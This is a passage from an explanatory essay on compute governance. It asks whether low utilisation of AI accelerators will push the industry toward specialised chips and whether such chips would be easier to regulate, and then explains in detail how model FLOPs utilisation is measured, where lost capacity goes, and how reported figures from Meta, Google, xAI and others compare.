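# Specialised AI chips: will low utilisation bring them about, and are they easier to govern?

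## The two claims and the chips they concern

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference means running the finished model. Both take enormous amounts of arithmetic but usually leave a good part of the hardware's arithmetic capacity idle.

That idleness is the basis for two claims in compute governance, the field concerned with using control over computing hardware, or knowledge of it, to govern AI. The first is a forecast that the waste will push the industry away from general accelerators, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres, and towards chips with a narrower purpose. The second is that governments will find the narrower chips easier to control, because fewer firms make them and fewer people need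 them for anything else.

### From the CPU to the bitcoin miner

Every chip designer trades flexibility against performance. Tim Hwang, then a researcher affiliated with the MIT Media Lab, set out the options for AI in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is at the flexible end, with a few powerful cores that can run almost any program. A GPU spreads work over many weaker cores, which works badly when a task's steps must follow one another but very well when the task splits into thousands of identical pieces. Tasks that split this way include drawing the frames of a video game and running a neural network, which is mostly matrix multiplications.

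Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) come further along, followed by application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). An FPGA is a grid of logic blocks that a programmer wires together after the chip has left the factory, while an ASIC's wiring can't easily be changed after manufacture. An ASIC takes a lot of time and money to design, so it is only worth making in large numbers. The best-known AI ASIC is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google reported that the TPU ran inference 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and CPUs of the time. Nvidia objected that the comparison left out its newest GPUs, and Hwang pointed out that the industry had no common benchmark to settle the matter.

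The word ASIC doesn't reliably indicate how specialised a chip is. It often means a chip that a company has designed for its own workload, and that workload can be broad. Google's early TPUs did only inference, but by 2017 it had a version that also trained models. In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim, a computer engineer who became one of the main writers on compute governance, classed TPUs with GPUs as still fairly general. GPUs, meanwhile, have become more specialised as Nvidia has added circuits for AI arithmetic. Specialisation is therefore a matter of degree, and a GPU and an ASIC can be similarly specialised.

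Fixed-function chips, such as the video decoder in a television, are the most specialised. Bitcoin mining is the clearest example. Miners compute a single unchanging mathematical function over and over, so a designer can lay it out in silicon and leave out everything else. Miners have used such chips since January 2013, according to *AI ASICs Explained*, a guide from the mining-industry site Hashrate Index. These chips are extremely efficient but useless for any other purpose. They also depend on the task staying the same, and AI models have so far kept changing.

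### Who makes a chip

A company such as Nvidia, Google or Amazon designs the chip but usually owns no factory. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips, and for advanced AI chips the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) ranks HBM as the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC or another contractor then packages the chip, joining memory and processor into one unit. The foundry depends on equipment makers, above all ASML in the Netherlands, the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that pattern the finest features onto silicon. Policy writers call a step with so few suppliers a chokepoint, because restricting those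 suppliers restricts everyone downstream. TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's custom chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. The main exception is Huawei, which built up a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

### Where the forecast comes from

For decades the economics favoured general-purpose chips. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, so a firm that wanted more speed could often wait for faster CPUs. CPU makers could also spread their costs over a huge market. In *AI Chips* (2020), a report from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that both advantages were fading. Transistor counts were taking longer to double, and the AI market had grown large enough to cover the cost of developing specialised chips. They estimated that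 AI chips were tens to thousands of times more efficient than CPUs on AI work, and that a thousandfold advantage equalled 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's law.

The CSET report counts GPUs as specialised AI chips, along with FPGAs and AI-specific ASICs. It documents the shift away from CPUs, and the thousandfold gains it reports are gains over CPUs. The forecast about low utilisation concerns a further shift, from GPUs to narrower chips, and the report's headline numbers don't measure the gains from that shift.

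There is also reason to expect the further step to yield less. In Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), a long interview with Heim, the podcast host Robert Wiblin guessed that moving AI work from CPUs to chips suited to it had brought a gain of 10 to 100 times, and added that the industry cannot get the same gain twice. Heim broadly agreed but said the difference is often larger.

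Today's accelerators have capacity they cannot use, and this could still justify another round. A chip's data sheet gives its peak performance, the number of operations per second it can theoretically do at a given number format. Real workloads achieve some fraction of that, called the utilisation, because a processor can only work on data that has arrived. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim called the surplus a "processing overhang", meaning that the arithmetic units could process data faster than memory and interconnect (the links that carry data within and between chips) could deliver inputs or carry away results. Utilisation in big training runs is difficult to measure.

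Heim inferred from this that more memory bandwidth, even with no extra arithmetic, would make hardware more capable, and he suspected that a better interconnect would release a lot of hidden performance. He did not conclude that the industry needed specialised chips, and his own example counts against that conclusion. When Nvidia replaced its V100 GPU with the A100, it doubled the speed of matrix arithmetic, but it also doubled the bandwidth on the board and between boards. So a maker of general accelerators was working on the bottleneck while still building GPUs. Heim left open whether someone could build much faster hardware just for transformers, the network design behind most language models, and why AI-only ASICs had not yet appeared.

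Engineers have since argued that idle arithmetic units call for a new kind of chip. In *RPU*, the Harvard researchers Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) observe that GPUs' arithmetic speed is growing faster than their memory bandwidth. Models that reason at length make the mismatch worse because they write long outputs and do few operations for each byte they fetch from memory. This lowers utilisation and raises the energy used per answer, so the researchers propose a "reasoning processing unit" designed mainly for memory bandwidth. Their proposal is the most concrete version of the forecast, but it concerns inference, whereas governance writers usually have in mind low utilisation in training runs.

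### Where the policy claim comes from

Hwang was also among the first to suggest governing AI through hardware. He wrote that hardware comes from a more centralised industry than software and data do, and that governments can monitor it more easily. But he was writing about hardware in general, and specialised chips worried him. Cheap, low-power inference chips would let people with bad intentions run a model on their own devices, away from the cloud companies that might otherwise notice and cut them off. They would also spread surveillance cameras that recognise faces without a network connection. And if a manufacturer hard-wires a flawed model into a chip, the chip has to be replaced to fix it. Hwang expected training to stay in a small number of data centres and inference to spread across many devices.

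Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the general case for compute governance its standard form. They named four properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and skilled people:

- Large-scale AI computing is detectable. It takes thousands of chips in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw the power to match.
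- Compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. A published algorithm, by contrast, can spread without limit.
- It is quantifiable, since a regulator can count chips and read their specifications.
- Its supply is concentrated. A handful of firms dominate design, fabrication and lithography.

None of the four depends on chips becoming more specialised than they already are. A data centre full of GPUs has them all, and so would one full of narrower chips. The policy claim also requires that specialisation strengthen at least one of them or make a rule less burdensome for outsiders.

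Heim supplied the extra step in Wiblin and Harris. Wiblin had put a common objection to him: people use chips for everything, so a government that wants to govern AI through chips may have to govern all chips, with a large "bycatch" of annoyed industries. Heim accepted that this would be hopeless for compute as a whole. His answer was that AI already runs on a distinct class of processor, very good at one kind of mathematics and mostly found in data centres, and that a regulator who went after that class would touch probably less than 1% of all chips. (Wiblin asked whether that meant 1% of chips or of computing power. Chips, it turned out; the share of computing power would be higher.)

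### Two meanings of "easier to govern"

On Heim's reading, a chip is easy to govern if restricting it would affect few people outside the target group. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2022, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all chips from the most advanced manufacturing processes, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They recommended that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same recommendation for a proposed international agreement on chips.

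These figures support compute governance more than the case for specialisation. The tiny category already includes Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, so a regulator gets most of the benefit without anybody building a narrower chip. More specialisation could remove the remaining overlap, the scientists and businesses who use the same high-end hardware for work unrelated to AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes compute governance to date as a "blunt instrument", and lists as an open research question how big that overlap is and which specifications would separate the two groups.

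A second overlap is within AI, where the same accelerators can do both training and inference. If a treaty restricted training but permitted inference, an inspector could not tell from the chip which of the two it was doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses inference-only chips as a remedy. However, manufacturers design chips to be good at inference and seldom make them bad at training. A chip that is efficient at inference would also have to be incapable of training, as a bitcoin miner is.

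The other meaning of "easier to govern" is that a government needs the cooperation of fewer suppliers. Markus Anderljung wrote in his notes on compute for *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (2021) that a smaller number of companies and countries, especially allied ones, can more easily coordinate on monitoring or restrictions. Heim considered this advantage less secure than excludability and quantifiability. He called those two fundamental features of compute and described the concentrated supply chain as a "state of affairs" that could in theory change, though he did not expect it to soon.

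A technology can fit one of the two meanings without fitting the other. ASML's lithography machines have only one supplier, which is ideal for a government seeking cooperation, but they also produce the chips in phones and laptops, so a careless restriction would affect many people outside AI. Conversely, a type of chip could have no buyers outside AI but a dozen different designers. If each big cloud company orders its own custom chip, specialisation could reduce the number of bystanders while increasing the number of designers.

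Specialisation could also make governance harder on both readings. Sastry and colleagues observe that more specialised architectures let a dollar buy more operations each year. Governing AI through compute works best when a dangerous capability takes a lot of expensive hardware in one place, so cheaper operations make any fixed level of capability somewhat harder to govern. However, they add that as long as bigger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable systems will still come from a small number of developers with very large clusters. This protects control over frontier systems but does little to control older capabilities as chips get cheaper.

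### Six premises to test

Put together, the argument from idle arithmetic to better rules needs all of the following.

1. The loss is large. Training runs leave a substantial part of their chips' peak performance unused, and the usual measure of this captures a real loss.
2. The chip's generality causes it. If the time goes on waiting for the network, on software or on broken machines, a narrower chip may wait just as long.
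3. Specialised designs recover it, and do so against the best current GPU, which is a much harder comparison than a CPU.
4. Buyers adopt them, even though models change, software takes years to build up and a new chip can arrive after the workload it was meant for.
5. Supply becomes more concentrated, or the target becomes narrower. Either would do, but an advocate should say which.
6. Rules therefore work better. A regulator has to be able to define the chips in law, stop them from reaching the wrong buyers and find out where they went.

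The first four premises make up the forecast, and the last two make up the policy claim. The policy claim could still be true if the forecast's reasoning were wrong, since companies may buy specialised chips for reasons unrelated to utilisation, such as the price of Nvidia's chips. But a correct forecast is of no use to a regulator if specialisation neither concentrates supply nor narrows the target of regulation. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 26% chance.

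## Measuring how much of its chips a training run uses

The forecast about specialised chips begins with a percentage: the share of their arithmetic capacity that training runs use. Engineers usually measure it as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. MFU compares the operations a run needs with the operations its chips could do on paper in the same time:

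MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

To calculate MFU, an engineer only has to measure how many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) the run handles per second. The other terms come from the model's design and the chip's data sheet. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a researcher can even calculate MFU in a simulator, without using a real chip. This makes MFU convenient, but any mistake in counting the operations carries directly into the result.

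### Counting the operations

The usual rule is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to determine how each parameter should change. This takes four more FLOP, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate the parameter's adjustment.

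In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The rule therefore applies only to the active parameters, those used for that token.

Six per parameter leaves out the core of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, and they grow with the length of the context. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes the full count from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model:

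FLOP per token = 6N + 12LHQT

Here N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of a head and T the context length in tokens. The model's width is H × Q. In a standard transformer N is roughly 12 × L × width², so the attention term is about T / (6 × width) times the first term. For a model 8,192 wide with a context of 4,096 tokens, the ratio is about 8%, and many engineers ignore the attention term. With a context of 131,072 tokens, attention takes more than twice as many operations as everything else.

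Small models are narrow, so attention matters at shorter context lengths for them. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which covers training software for Nvidia and Huawei chips, reports that attention made up 18.8% of all operations in a model of half a billion parameters and 26.5% in one of 130 million, both at a context length of 4,096 tokens. In a guide for its customers, the cloud company CoreWeave recommends using the full formula once the context length is a meaningful fraction of the width.

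The full formula also slightly overstates utilisation. A language model uses only earlier tokens when processing each token, so about half of the comparisons between tokens have no effect. The formula counts them all, even when the software skips that half.

### One run, several answers

Suppose a company trains a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 Nvidia H100s, and processes 900,000 tokens per second. Each token needs 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion FLOP, so the run needs 378 quadrillion FLOP/s. An H100's peak at 16 bits is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the thousand chips have a combined peak of 989 quadrillion FLOP/s. The MFU is 378 / 989, or about 38%. At this speed, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 193 days, compared with 74 days at 100% MFU.

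The same 900,000 tokens per second can also produce quite different percentages:

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 FLOP per parameter, dense 16-bit peak | 38% |
| Attention added, for a model 8,192 wide with 80 layers and a 4,096-token context | 41% |
| A complete repeat of the forward pass added | 51% |
| Half of the operations at 16 bits and half at 8 bits, each against its own peak | 29% |
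| Dense 8-bit peak | 19% |
| "Sparse" 16-bit peak | 19% |

Number format makes the largest legitimate difference to the utilisation figure. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its 8-bit peak is 1,978 trillion FLOP/s. The right peak is the one for the format the run uses. If the company trains at 16 bits, 38% is the fair figure, because a 16-bit run can't reach the 8-bit peak. If it trains at 8 bits and still processes only 900,000 tokens per second, the fair figure is 19%.

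Many runs now mix formats. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) handle this by calculating an effective peak. They work out how long the chip would need at full speed for each format's share of the operations, then divide the total operations by the total time. They followed about 30 days of training on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, during which the training team switched several times from a mix of 4, 8 and 16 bits to 16 bits alone for debugging. The chips did about as many operations per second as before, but the effective peak was lower, so the reported MFU went up. A team that moves to 8 bits can expect its training to speed up and its MFU to fall.

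The sparse peak is the wrong number for ordinary training. Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip multiplications by zero when two of every four parameters are zero, and the "with sparsity" figure on the data sheet is double the dense figure because it is calculated as if they always do. CoreWeave tells its customers to use the dense figure, and published MFU figures use it too.

The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and compute them again. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) counts these repeated operations and MFU doesn't, so HFU is always at least as high. MFU is the better guide to how fast the model is learning, while HFU better reflects how much computation the chips are doing. If the company in the example repeated the whole forward pass, its chips would do eight FLOP per parameter instead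 of six, and HFU would be 51%.

Confusing total with active parameters produces an obvious error. Beam, an MoE model discussed below, has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token, and counting all of them would give it an MFU of about 450%. Subtler mistakes are harder to notice. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best in the fleet. Its model compressed each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the training software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048. The corrected figure was 18%.

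### Why a "busy" GPU says little

Most monitoring tools show a figure called GPU utilisation, which can be near 100% during a run whose MFU is 20%. According to CoreWeave, Nvidia's standard counter records the fraction of time in which at least one kernel, a small program running on the GPU, is active. A kernel counts the same whether it uses a small part of the chip or all of it, even if it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

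A more useful counter records how often the tensor cores are active. These units multiply matrices, and on an H100 they can do 16 times as many operations per cycle as the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the chip's actual clock speed as a fraction of its maximum, and call the result overall FLOP utilisation. Calculating it requires no knowledge of the model, so a mistake in the formula for the model's operations can't distort it, but it includes recomputed work and the padding that fills out awkwardly shaped matrices. They tested it on 500 matrix multiplications of random size for each combination of GPU and number format. After they corrected for padding, it was within two percentage points of the true utilisation at least 95% of the time.

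Their measurements also show that a run cannot reach 100%. An H100's 16-bit peak assumes that the tensor cores run at 1,830 MHz. When the engineers had an H100 multiply large 16-bit matrices without a break, power and heat limits held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz. At that speed, a chip with no idle cycles would score about 74%. The run in the example, at 38%, would be getting about half of what its chips could sustain, which is still a large loss, though smaller than the raw figure suggests.

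### What companies report

Google set the early benchmark with PaLM, which it trained on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips at an MFU of 46%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) still uses that figure as a reference point. In 2024 Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% at 16-bit precision for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Both models are dense, and CoreWeave's guide puts the MFU of well-tuned dense training at large scale near 40%.

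More recent figures are lower, and the most informative comes from an MoE model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for the main stage of training, on 6,144 Nvidia B300-generation GPUs. The company counted six FLOP per active parameter and used a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. It left out attention, which would have added about 2%, and this stage involved no recomputation.

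The 21% is for steady running. After each restart, the system typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal MFU, and the average was 18% with those periods included. Neither figure includes the time when training had stopped. Reflection AI accounts for that separately in goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that survived into the finished model, which was 77% over the 21.9 days. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%. A rough check gives a similar result. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens, at six FLOP per parameter per token, takes about 13% of the computation the chips could theoretically have done in 21.9 days. The company used the cluster for something else for 1.7 of those days. Reflection AI could therefore truthfully report the utilisation of this run as 21%, 18% or 14%.

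Later stages of Beam's training used longer contexts and had lower measured utilisation, with a median of 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Some of that fall may come from the counting method, which leaves out attention, a part of the computation that grows with context.

For a whole fleet, the best evidence is again from Pedersen and colleagues. They found that MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks across a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters, and they say engineers consider 35% to 50% healthy. But only about a fifth of the workloads had MFU data, and nobody knows whether MFU was higher or lower in the rest.

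They also studied 608 training jobs that a research group at Nvidia ran on H100s in August and September 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. MFU averaged 25.1%, and the hardware counters averaged 25.0%. For individual jobs the two measures differed by about six percentage points on average, partly because the training software had miscounted the operations of 82 jobs. The counters don't rely on a formula for the number of operations, and they confirm that the tensor cores lost about three quarters of their potential output to being idle or slowed. A fleet contains many small, untuned experiments, so its average should be lower than the MFU of a company's flagship run.

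### The xAI figure

The lowest widely cited figure is 11%. In spring 2026 The Information reported that MFU at Elon Musk's company xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, had been about 11% in recent weeks. Its source had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm told the outlet that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low.

The memo's existence is well supported. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* had described it in April. In the memo, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president, called the company's training performance "embarrassingly low" and promised a significant improvement within two months. The article gives no percentage.

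Neither report explains what the 11% measures. It could describe one large run or an average over many, and the chips, the number format and the treatment of restarts are unknown. These unknown factors could account for much of the difference between 11% and 40%. If xAI divided by the 8-bit peak while training at 16 bits, the usual calculation would give 22%. If it averaged over all its chips, including idle ones, chips that ran at 33% for a third of the time would give 11%. The Information attributes the low figure partly to idle time, describing training as "bursty", with quiet periods while researchers study their results. Such waiting would lower a fleet's average without affecting the MFU of any single run.

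Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, took the 11% figure to mean that only about 60,000 of the GPUs were in use. But every GPU could be switched on and busy all day at an MFU of 11%. The same article credits Meta with 43% and Google with 46% across "their fleets", without a source. Those numbers match the published results for Llama 3 and PaLM, which were single training runs from 2024 and 2022.

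The 11% is therefore poor evidence about GPUs in general. Meta got about 40% from H100s, and xAI's management regarded its result as a failure it could quickly fix.

### TPUs and GPUs on the same basis

If generality were the main reason for low utilisation, Google's TPUs should have much higher utilisation than GPUs. The closest comparison comes from tests of AXLearn, Apple's software for training models on different makers' chips. The benchmark site Wizwand lists the results in *LLM Training on Llama2 7B* and *LLM Training on Llama2-7B tpu-v5p-512*. Both use the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and each system has 256 chips (the "512" in the TPU system's name is the number of cores, two per chip).

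| Training software | MFU on H100 | MFU on TPU v5p |
|---|---|---|
| AXLearn | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| MaxText | 54.7% | 61.6% |
| PyTorch FSDP | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| Megatron-LM | 44.9% | not listed |

With the best software on each side, the TPU's MFU is 11.5 percentage points higher than the H100's. Changing the software on the H100s moved their MFU by almost 25 points. The H100s were much faster despite their lower MFU, finishing a training step in 1.4 seconds, against 2.5 for the TPUs. A TPU v5p has less than half the H100's peak speed, so it can use a larger share of its capacity and still do less work.

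The kind of model matters at least as much as the kind of chip. On 512 TPU v5p chips, AXLearn reached 68% utilisation with the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to Wizwand's *LLM Training on Llama2 70B (tpu-v5p-1024)*. On the same system, it reached just under 32% with an MoE model, according to Wizwand's *LLM Training on Qwen-3 30B-A3B (tpu-v5p-1024)*. It is therefore risky to attribute the gap between PaLM's 46% and Beam's 21% to the TPU.

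TPU scores also fall as systems grow. *AXLearn* (2025), Apple's paper on the software, reports a drop from 63.0% on 256 chips to 52.4% on 4,096 in one series, and from 40.6% on 8,192 chips to 37.6% on 32,768 in another. At that size the TPUs score in the same range as Meta's H100s.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Cornell University, shows a much larger gap. On a small training job with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lists utilisation of 50.9% for Google's TPU v6e and 4.9% for Nvidia's older A100 GPU. But its tool calculates the two figures differently. It divides the GPU's work by the length of the whole training step, and the TPU's only by the time the chip spent actively doing the model's operations. Time spent waiting therefore lowers the GPU's score but not the TPU's. The TPUs completed each step three times as fast, and a v6e has about three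 times the peak speed of an A100. This suggests that, with equal numbers of chips, the two were using about the same share of their capacity.

Researchers can avoid this kind of mismatch by counting the operations themselves. *ForgeTrain* did this for Huawei's Ascend chips. It first checked that its formula exactly reproduced the operation count for a model on H100s, then applied the formula to the Ascend models instead of relying on the training software's figures.

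The same approach gives a rough MFU for Ironwood, a more recent TPU. Liang and Mehta's *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood* describes training DeepSeek-V3, a large MoE model, on 256 of the chips. Each chip processed 2,590 tokens per second at 16 bits and 3,307 at 8 bits. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood) performance optimizations* gives a peak of 4,614 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, twice the 16-bit rate. Leaving out attention computation, MFU was about 25% at 16 bits and 16% at 8 bits. Switching to 8 bits made training 28% faster but cut MFU by more than a third.

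The 16-bit figure is on nearly the same basis as Beam's 21%, since both are for MoE models in steady running and leave out attention. The TPU's utilisation is four percentage points higher, but it used 256 chips, while Beam used 6,144. In Apple's tests, going from 256 TPUs to 4,096 lowered utilisation by more than ten points.

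## Finding where the lost capacity goes

An MFU of 40% doesn't show why the other 60% was lost. An engineer looking for the cause usually starts with a single chip, checking whether it is waiting for its own memory and then whether it is waiting for other chips. She then looks at how the work is scheduled, whether any machines are slow or broken, and how long the cluster had no jobs running. A more specialised chip might fix some of these problems, but it can't reduce the time lost waiting for repairs, such as the replacement of a faulty cable.

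### Waiting for memory

The roofline rule estimates how far memory limits a chip's speed:

attainable FLOP/s = the lower of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip does for each byte it moves. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and, according to the teaching page *The roofline*, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the peak by the bandwidth gives 295 operations per byte. A task with at least that intensity is compute-bound, which means it can in principle keep the arithmetic units busy. A task that does 30 operations per byte is memory-bound and can't get above about 10% of the peak, however good its software.

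The large matrix multiplications in ordinary training clear this threshold easily. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations, and the chip moves 3d² numbers, since it reads two matrices and writes one. At two bytes per number, the intensity is d/3. With d = 8,192, it is about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times the H100's threshold. With d = 600, it is only 200, and the chip can reach at most two thirds of its peak. Engineers have to cut matrices into pieces to spread them over many chips, and if the pieces get too small, a compute-bound task becomes memory-bound.

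Training also includes steps that use each number only once or twice, such as rescaling the values that pass between layers. The intensity of these steps stays low at any size. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. It does half an operation per byte.

Generating text uses much less of a chip's capacity than training does. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses. Roitman gives the example of a model with 140 GB of parameters (about 70 billion at 16 bits each) answering a single user. For each token, the hardware reads 140 GB and does 140 billion operations, or one per byte. Nvidia's older A100 needs 156 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so it runs at 0.6% of that peak. An H100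 would run at 0.3%.

When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, memory traffic is close to its maximum while the tensor cores are mostly idle, and serving extra users takes almost no extra time. If the chip answers 100 people at once, it can use each parameter 100 times after reading it once, which raises the intensity of that part of the work to about 100. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason high-volume services batch their requests so aggressively.

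Batching doesn't help with reading the KV cache, the intermediate results the model stores for each conversation, because users can't share them. The cache grows with the length of the text. According to *GQLA* (2026), a paper on a more efficient form of attention, ordinary attention does only about one operation per byte it reads from the cache. A service with many users and long conversations can therefore remain memory-bound even with large batches.

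The threshold has been rising. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The number of operations per byte needed to be compute-bound rose from 156 on the A100 to 295 on the H100. Roitman puts a typical forward pass in training at 200 or more operations per byte. A pass at exactly 200 would be compute-bound on an A100 but memory-bound on an H100.

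The low utilisation comes from the balance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, not from the GPU's generality, and a designer can change that balance without making the chip more specialised. *GQLA* compares the H800, a Chinese-market version of the H100, with the H20-3e, which Nvidia cut down further to meet export rules. The H20-3e has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed and more memory bandwidth, so it needs only about 31 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. When generating text for one user, it reaches 3% of its peak, compared with 0.3% for the H800. Most of that improvement comes from the lower peak. Google's TPUs are somewhat more specialised than GPUs, but Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, describe both as inefficient at generation.

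### Generation inside training

Until recently, slow generation mainly concerned companies that serve models to users. Reinforcement learning has made it a training problem too. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *RPEG*, point out that these three stages need different things from the hardware. Scoring and adjusting can process whole answers in parallel, while generation has to produce one token at a time and becomes more memory-bound as the KV cache grows.

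Generation also takes up much of the training time. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), it accounted for 49% of the average training step of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 58% when answers were longer. *TAILROLL* (2026) gives a range of 50% to 76%. *ROSE* (2026) puts the share above 70% for models trained as agents, which use tools and wait for the results. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generation can use 70% of computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens, and HBM bandwidth is the main limit on generation speed.

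This can sharply lower a run's average utilisation. If generation takes 60% of each step's time at 5% utilisation, and the rest runs at 40%, as in a well-tuned ordinary run, the average is 19%.

Part of the loss comes from how the work is organised. Answers vary greatly in length, and in the simplest arrangement no chip starts training until the last answer is complete. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on several kinds of Nvidia GPU. In one of its tasks, writing database queries, 99% of the answers had at most 1,400 tokens but the longest had 15,000. GPUs that finish early stand idle, and those still working become less efficient because their batches shrink and they end up reading all the parameters for a handful of answers.

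Together these two effects waste 17% to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step. Jacob and colleagues compared the actual run with the best generation speed they could get on the same GPU, so their figure leaves out the arithmetic capacity that even well-batched generation can't use. Other measured losses are similar or larger. The processors generating answers in *TAILROLL* were idle for 17% to 57% of the generation stage. In *BatchGen* (2026), the last few answers, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took 30% to 80% of the generation time, while most of the GPUs were idle.

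Better scheduling recovers much of this on existing GPUs. Jacob and colleagues let idle GPUs start training on the answers that were ready, and Besta and colleagues raised hardware utilisation by up to 30% by planning the stages together. The idle time at the end of each round is mainly a software problem, although chip designers would need to address the memory limits on generation.

### Waiting for other chips

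A large model needs many chips, and they have to exchange results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an analysis from 2024, describes four ways to divide the work:

- In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. The copies exchange their proposed adjustments to the parameters once per training step.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices between chips, which have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Engineers usually keep it within a group of chips joined by very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink.
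- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. The chips pass results from one block to the next, as on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism applies to MoE models and places different experts on different chips. In every layer that has experts, the chips send tokens to the right experts and collect the results.

Large training runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B's training used 64 copies of the model, each divided into 8 pipeline stages, with each stage's matrices split 8 ways, for a total of 4,096 GPUs. Combining the methods keeps traffic down because the data each method moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of chips is the product of all the splits.

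Communication only lowers utilisation when the chip can't calculate at the same time. The imaginary run from the previous section trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 H100s, at 900,000 tokens per second. If each batch has 4 million tokens, a step lasts 4.4 seconds. If the engineers split each copy of the model across eight GPUs and exchange adjustments at 16 bits, each GPU has to send about 35 GB per step, by the standard formula in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This takes 0.7 seconds over a network link of 400 gigabits per second. The run loses 16% of its time if the GPUs stop and wait, and very little if they send one layer's adjustments while calculating another's.

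Communication for tensor parallelism is harder to overlap with arithmetic because the next calculation needs the combined result. It also produces most of the traffic, accounting for more than 99% in the models of 39 to 145 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. In records they obtained from a company training five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, communication peaked at between 20% and 55% of the training time, depending on the model. Any communication that overlapped with arithmetic wouldn't count as a loss.

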